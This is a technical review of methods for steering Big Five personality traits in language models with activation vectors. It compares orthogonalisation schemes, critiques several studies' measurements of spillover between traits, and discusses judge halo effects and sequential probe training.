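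The Gram–Schmidt process takes the directions one at a time. It keeps the first, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, and rescales the result to length 1. Each later direction loses whatever lies along all the earlier ones. For extraversion followed by openness,

new dO = (dO − 0.682·dE) / √(1 − 0.682²)

The new openness direction has a cosine of √(1 − 0.682²) = 0.73 with the old one, while the extraversion direction doesn't change. If orthogonalisation started with openness, extraversion would change instead, so the result depends on an arbitrary order.

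Löwdin's method treats all directions alike. It stacks them as the rows of a matrix D, computes their cosine matrix G, and takes

new D = G^(−1/2) D

This gives the perpendicular set closest to the original directions. Extraversion and openness start 47 degrees apart, so each turns 21.5 degrees away from the other and keeps a cosine similarity of 0.93 with its original direction.

Soft whitening uses the same formula but replaces G with (1 − γ)G + γI, where I is the identity matrix, which G would equal if the directions were already perpendicular. Setting γ to 0 gives Löwdin's method, and setting it to 1 leaves the directions unchanged. A researcher can also subtract the shared part only for pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold, or subtract only a fraction of it.

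The next table shows the results of applying these methods to the pair with a cosine of 0.682. The last two columns show the predicted side effect on the other trait's original direction, as a share of the effect on the steered trait's original direction.

| Method | New cosine | Extraversion with its original | Openness with its original | Side effect of steering extraversion | Side effect of steering openness |
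|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 68% | 68% |
| Gram–Schmidt, extraversion first | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 68% | 0% |
| Löwdin | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 39% | 39% |
| Soft whitening, γ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 58% | 58% |
| Subtracting half the shared part | 0.42 | 1 | 0.95 | 68% | 44% |

Both Gram–Schmidt and Löwdin orthogonalisation make the new directions perpendicular to each other, but not always to the other traits' original directions. If the original directions describe the traits correctly, steering one trait should still change the others somewhat after either method.

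To prevent steering one trait from changing any of the others, a researcher would have to subtract the other four original directions from each trait's vector. With the published cosines, the new openness vector would have a cosine of only 0.66 with the original. This would also be the wrong correction if the overlap came from the example texts, because the original openness direction would then contain some extraversion unrelated to openness.

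### A test of every pair of traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim tested orthogonalisation on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they added the direction in one run and subtracted it with equal strength in another, while the model answered interview versions of questions from the Big Five Inventory. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. They measured each effect as the score with positive steering minus the score with negative steering, so it can range from −4 to 4.

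They compared six sets of vectors:

- C0: the original directions
- C1: soft whitening
- C2: Gram–Schmidt
- C3: subtracting the shared part for pairs with a cosine above 0.5
- C4: subtracting half the shared part for those pairs
- C5: Löwdin's method

These are the results for the original and the fully orthogonalised directions. Each cell gives the change in the steered trait, followed by the largest change in any other trait.

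| Steered trait | Llama, C0 | Llama, C5 | Ministral, C0 | Ministral, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; N −3.5 | 2.9; N −3.0 | 3.3; A 3.3 | 3.1; A 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; N −2.9 | 2.9; A 2.6 | 2.2; N −2.0 | 2.4; A 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; N −3.1 | 3.0; N −2.5 | 3.1; A 3.3 | 3.3; A 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; C 2.8 | 3.7; N −3.1 | 2.7; N −3.3 | 2.8; N −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; A −3.1 | 3.2; A −3.1 | 0.7; E −1.2 | 0.1; E −1.1 |

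Steering openness in Llama changed neuroticism more than openness itself. That contradicts the simple linear prediction, unless neuroticism scores respond more strongly to the same change in reading. Full orthogonalisation reduced the largest side effect in seven of the ten cases. On average, the largest side effect fell by 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. The neuroticism direction hardly worked in Ministral with or without orthogonalisation, so overlap with the other directions can't be the main reason it failed.

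The linear account predicts some spillover after C5. The vectors kept 0.83 to 0.94 of their original signal, which appears to mean their cosines with their original directions. Under Löwdin's method, the squares of a new vector's cosines with the five original directions sum to 1. A vector whose cosine with its own original is 0.83 must therefore still overlap with the others, for example by having a cosine of 0.28 with each of the other four. This is less overlap than the original directions usually had, yet most of the side effects barely shrank.

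### Cases where orthogonalisation worked

The appendix shows how steering each trait affects every other trait for C1 to C5. The averages below ignore the signs of the changes.

| Vectors | Largest cosine left in Llama | Llama, steered trait | Llama, other traits | Ministral, steered trait | Ministral, other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| C2 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
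| C3 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| C4 | 0.53 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| C5 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Gram–Schmidt (C2) reduced spillover most. In Llama, its agreeableness vector raised agreeableness by 2.7 points and lowered neuroticism by only 1.0, compared with 3.1 under C5. Its neuroticism vector still lowered agreeableness by 3.4 points. Gram–Schmidt could produce this asymmetry by protecting one direction of a pair at the expense of the other, but the researchers don't report the order in which they processed the traits.

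C3 removed one side effect almost completely. In Llama, the original extraversion vector raised extraversion by 3.0 and lowered neuroticism by 3.1. After C3, it still raised extraversion by 2.75 but changed neuroticism by only 0.13. The diagnostics show that C3 changed the extraversion vector most, and that the lowest cosine between any C3 vector and its original was 0.63. Subtracting one direction with a cosine of 0.78 would produce that value. The largest cosine remaining after C4 also implies an original overlap of about 0.78, which was probably between extraversion and neuroticism. In this case, removing a large geometric overlap also removed almost all of the behavioural side effect. However, the extraversion vector lowered conscientiousness more under C3 (−1.75) than under C4 (−0.88).

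Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim conclude that Gram–Schmidt destroyed the meaning of the traits, partly because the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors lowered the traits they were supposed to raise. A simpler explanation is a sign error. QR decomposition, which they used for Gram–Schmidt, can reverse a vector's direction. They report a retained signal of −1.00 for at least one vector, which means it is the original reversed and multiplying it by −1 would restore it.

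C1 seems to be a mislabelled copy of C5. Soft whitening should leave some overlap, but C1 left none, and its range of retained signal matches C5's exactly. If the vectors are the same, the differences between their results are run-to-run variation. Trait effects differ between the two by about 0.1 points on average and by at most 0.33. Openness steering's effect on neuroticism weakens by more than this, from −3.5 to −3.0.

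### Fluency and the size of the test

The orthogonalised vectors also seemed to make the text less fluent. These are the fluency scores in Llama, with positive steering before the slash and negative steering after it.

| Steered trait | Earlier baseline | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5.0 / 3.8 | C1: 4.1 / 3.2; C2: 4.3 / 2.8; C3 to C5: about 4.4 / 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.8 / 3.5 | C1: 4.3 / 3.1 |
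| Extraversion | 4.9 / 4.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 |

The researchers infer that orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs for fluent writing. But the baseline scores come from an earlier paper by Bhandari and colleagues, whose method already orthogonalised pairs with cosines above 0.5, so they are a poor baseline for the effect of orthogonalisation. The openness scores for C1 and C5 also differ by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although the vectors appear to be the same, so fluency scores vary considerably between runs. Measuring C0 again alongside the other conditions would give a better comparison.

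The published decimals suggest that each score comes from very few answers. When the researchers steered openness, every average was a multiple of one tenth, and the Big Five Inventory has ten openness questions. Almost all averages were multiples of one ninth for conscientiousness and agreeableness, which have nine questions each, and of one eighth for extraversion and neuroticism, which have eight each. The researchers therefore probably asked only the questions for the steered trait and had the judge score all five traits from those answers. If so, the neuroticism change of −3.5 comes from ten pairs of answers to questions about art, ideas and imagination.

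### Do the cosines predict which traits change?

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim reject the hypothesis that the directions are geometrically independent, partly because steering one trait changes others even after orthogonalisation. But geometric independence depends on the cosines between the original directions, not on how steering changes behaviour. The C5 vectors are perpendicular by construction, so if steering with them still changes other traits, perpendicular directions don't guarantee separate control.

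Cosines could still help predict which traits will change most. The paper has no complete table of effects for C0, but C4 keeps most of the original directions, so we can use its effects instead. We replace neuroticism with emotional stability, average the two effects within each pair of traits, and correlate the ten averages with the cosines in the earlier matrix. The correlation is 0.78 for Llama and 0.21 for Ministral.

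Much of the Llama correlation depends on one pair, conscientiousness and extraversion. Their cosine is only 0.04, and steering either one slightly lowered the other. Without this pair, the correlation falls to 0.48. The cosine matrix comes from an earlier study and probably doesn't describe exactly these vectors. So there is some sign that geometry predicts the pattern of spillover in Llama, but little in Ministral. A proper test would use cosines and C0 effects from the same vectors.

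### Gram–Schmidt on directions that barely overlap

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also reports that Gram–Schmidt removed the geometric overlap but hardly changed behaviour. The paper calls this a "geometry-behavior gap".

This result is unsurprising for the Big Five because the original directions overlapped so little. If every pair of directions had the same cosine, the lowest reported effective rank would fit a cosine of 0.13 or 0.29. Even with that much overlap, Gram–Schmidt would leave the last direction with a cosine of 0.98 or 0.91, respectively, with its original. Steering with nearly the same vector should produce nearly the same behaviour.

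The ad hoc traits overlapped more, so they are a more informative test, but the abstract doesn't report their behavioural results separately. It also doesn't report how much steering one trait changed the others before orthogonalisation, so "negligible behavioral change" could mean that large side effects persisted or that there were few to remove.

### Small side effects in *PERSONA*

*PERSONA* reports much more selective steering. In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the strength of the compassionate vector. A judge scored extraversion and agreeableness from 0 to 100. The scores at layer 20 were as follows.

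| Strength of compassionate vector | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 98.4 |

Across layers 18 to 22, agreeableness rose by an average of 5.3 points per unit of steering strength, and extraversion by 0.6. Feng and colleagues conclude that the vectors are causally independent. But agreeableness started at 91 and had little room to rise, so the 5.3 may understate how strongly the steering affected the model.

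*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) deals with this problem by converting judge scores to log-odds. For a score p between 0 and 1, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 counts for more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.53. Applying this conversion to the whole range of the *PERSONA* test reduces the side effect from 15% of the intended change to 6%. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain why extraversion hardly moved.

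The model was already strongly extraverted throughout. The test also covers only one of the ten pairs of traits, so it can't show what compassionate steering does to conscientiousness or neuroticism. In the experiment by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, agreeableness steering changed neuroticism more than extraversion in Llama under C5.

Feng and colleagues also tested two vectors with a large overlap, nervous and careless, which have a cosine of 0.601. The linear prediction is that steering with one changes the other trait's score by 60% as much as its own. Steering with the nervous vector at strength 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, so carelessness rose 18% as much as nervousness, compared with the predicted 60%.

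The choice of scale does matter here, because carelessness started close to 0. In log-odds, the side effect is 38% of the intended one, which is still below the prediction but too large to ignore. Carelessness rose from 2.8 to 18.2, a noticeable change in the text that a developer who wanted only a more nervous character might not accept.

The side effects were additive. At strength 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Using both raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. A developer can therefore sometimes estimate the side effects of overlapping vectors in advance, at least at moderate strengths.

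### Later layers can mix the traits again

Even if two directions are perpendicular where the researcher adds a vector, a later layer can make steering one trait change the other. In the toy model, the extraversion and conscientiousness directions are perpendicular. Suppose a later layer adds half of the extraversion reading to the activation along the conscientiousness direction. Steering extraversion with strength 2 then raises the conscientiousness reading by 1.

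In general, for a small push, the effect on trait j's score in the final text is approximately

change in score j ≈ a × (gⱼ · dᵢ)

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the score, which measures how sensitive the score is to each number in the activation. It depends on all the later layers and may not point in the same direction as dⱼ, so making dᵢ perpendicular to dⱼ doesn't make it perpendicular to gⱼ. To prevent spillover, a researcher would have to measure how small changes in the activation affect all five scores, then choose a vector that changes only one.

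This also means spillover can be asymmetric. In Llama under C5, openness steering lowered neuroticism by 3.0, but neuroticism steering lowered openness by only 1.4. Cosine similarity can't account for this difference because it is the same in both directions. Differences in steering strength, layer or question set could contribute.

Hunter and colleagues found similar asymmetries without steering vectors. They used prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to raise 24 traits, mostly one at a time, and measured the effect on the others. The effect of trait A on trait B had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of B on A under fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 under reinforcement learning. If steering behaves more like fine-tuning than like reinforcement learning in this respect, the cosines would leave much of the spillover unexplained even if we knew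 them exactly.

They also found that models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait was targeted, and called this drift. Steering could cause drift too. A useful control would add random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors and score all five traits. Any change that the random vectors also produced would be a general effect of disturbing the model, not spillover from a particular trait.

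### Strong steering degrades the text

Across 50 behaviours, including personality traits, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that expression of the target behaviour rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Steering past the peak can also make the text incoherent. A judge might then score a rambling answer as careless or an agitated one as neurotic, even if the vector contained neither trait.

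Degraded writing could inflate the side effects in the experiment by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim. Their measure subtracts the score under negative steering from the score under positive steering, and negative openness steering after orthogonalisation produced text with a fluency of only about 2.8. Testing several steering strengths would help, because degraded writing can't explain a side effect that appears while the text is still fluent.

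The side effects of steering also depend on which component researchers steer. Izawa and colleagues found that adding persona vectors to the residual stream made the text less coherent, while adding them only to selected attention heads still changed the persona with less loss of coherence. The same approach might reduce spillover between the Big Five traits, but their experiments concern coherence rather than spillover.

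### One impression can colour every rating

A judge model's overall impression of an answer may affect all five trait ratings, just as the halo effect inflates trait correlations when people rate each other. A warm, confident answer about art could receive high scores for openness, agreeableness and extraversion and a low score for neuroticism. Orthogonalising the steering vectors would not prevent this bias.

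The Llama results look like a halo effect in the judge's scores. Steering openness under C5 raised the other three desirable traits by 1.9 to 3.0 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. But steering conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.1 while raising openness and agreeableness, so the judge did distinguish between some traits. Steering may also have changed all these traits in the text itself.

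Checks on judges usually don't test for a halo effect, in which a change in one trait shifts the judge's ratings of the others. Feng and colleagues compared their judge with three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91. They also obtained similar scores from judges made by three companies. These results show that the judge recognises the intended trait, but they don't rule out a halo effect, which human experts could share.

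Hunter and colleagues took more precautions. Their judge first checked whether each answer contained any evidence about a trait, and they discarded answers with none. They also removed questions whose reference answers differed on unintended traits. The typical side effect was about a quarter of the intended change, compared with roughly 70% for the C5 vectors in Llama. The two figures come from different traits, scales and ways of changing the model, so better scoring may account for only part of the gap.

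Instead of steering a model, researchers could have people edit a fixed set of answers to change only one trait. Any change in the judge's ratings of the other traits would then measure the halo directly, and researchers could use it to correct the spillover tables.

### Retraining each direction on steered activations

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe and colleagues try to prevent interference while computing the directions, using a method called sequential adaptive steering. It addresses a problem with steering several traits at once. The first vector changes the activations that reach later layers, so a second vector computed from unsteered activations may no longer suit them. This is plausible given the finding in *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* that a trait's direction depends on the active persona.

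The method works as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression probe for the first trait and use its weights as the steering vector.
2. Run the texts for the second trait through the model, some without steering and some with the first vector added at random strengths.
3. Train the second probe on all these activations, so that it has to recognise its trait whatever the strength of the first vector.
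4. Continue with the remaining traits, each time adding all the earlier vectors at random strengths.

If the second probe relied on the part it shares with the first trait, the random steering would disturb its readings, so training tends to produce a direction that overlaps less with the first vector. The result depends on the order of the traits, as it does with Gram–Schmidt. Unlike Gram–Schmidt, this method can also adjust for how the intervening layers transform the first vector.

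Hoppe and colleagues used the method to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once. They compared it with simple chaining, which uses vectors trained separately on unsteered activations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a large increase suggests less coherent writing.

| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
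|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Sequential adaptive steering | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Simple chaining | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Sequential vectors at random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

Sequential steering changed all three traits much more than chaining did and damaged the text less, raising perplexity by 46% compared with 173% for chaining. Scores on two standard tests of truthfulness and common sense stayed the same. The sequential vectors barely worked at random layers, so retraining alone isn't enough.

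Overlap might explain some of the trouble with chaining. Using the cosines from Bhandari and colleagues, pushing extraversion and neuroticism up and agreeableness down with equal strength changes the extraversion reading by only

1 − 0.246 − 0.456 = 0.30

The other two pushes cancel most of the intended change. The same calculation gives 1.10 for neuroticism and −1.31 for agreeableness. Chaining changed extraversion least and agreeableness most, but sequential steering did too, so this order alone doesn't show that overlap was the cause. Extraversion also had the least room to change.

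Hoppe and colleagues compared their vectors only with other probe vectors, which steered unreliably in *The Steerable Self*. This baseline may make their method look better than it is, and their result doesn't show that sequential training beats adding several difference-of-means vectors.

The low cosines between the sequential vectors are also weak evidence that the method makes the traits independent, because the conference poster shows each trait being steered at a different layer.

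The scoring could also produce a halo effect, in which evidence of one trait affects the scores for others. The steered model answered all 44 questionnaire items in one list, and GPT-4 scored the whole list at once. In one example, the steered model responded to a statement about having few artistic interests by saying it was a "total diva" who always had to be the star. This reply gives plenty of evidence about extraversion and almost none about interest in art, but GPT-4 still had to turn it into an openness score.

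Hoppe and colleagues describe the changes in openness and conscientiousness as minimal, but their results table leaves out both traits. To measure spillover, they would need to steer one trait at a time with the sequential vectors and publish the scores for all five traits.
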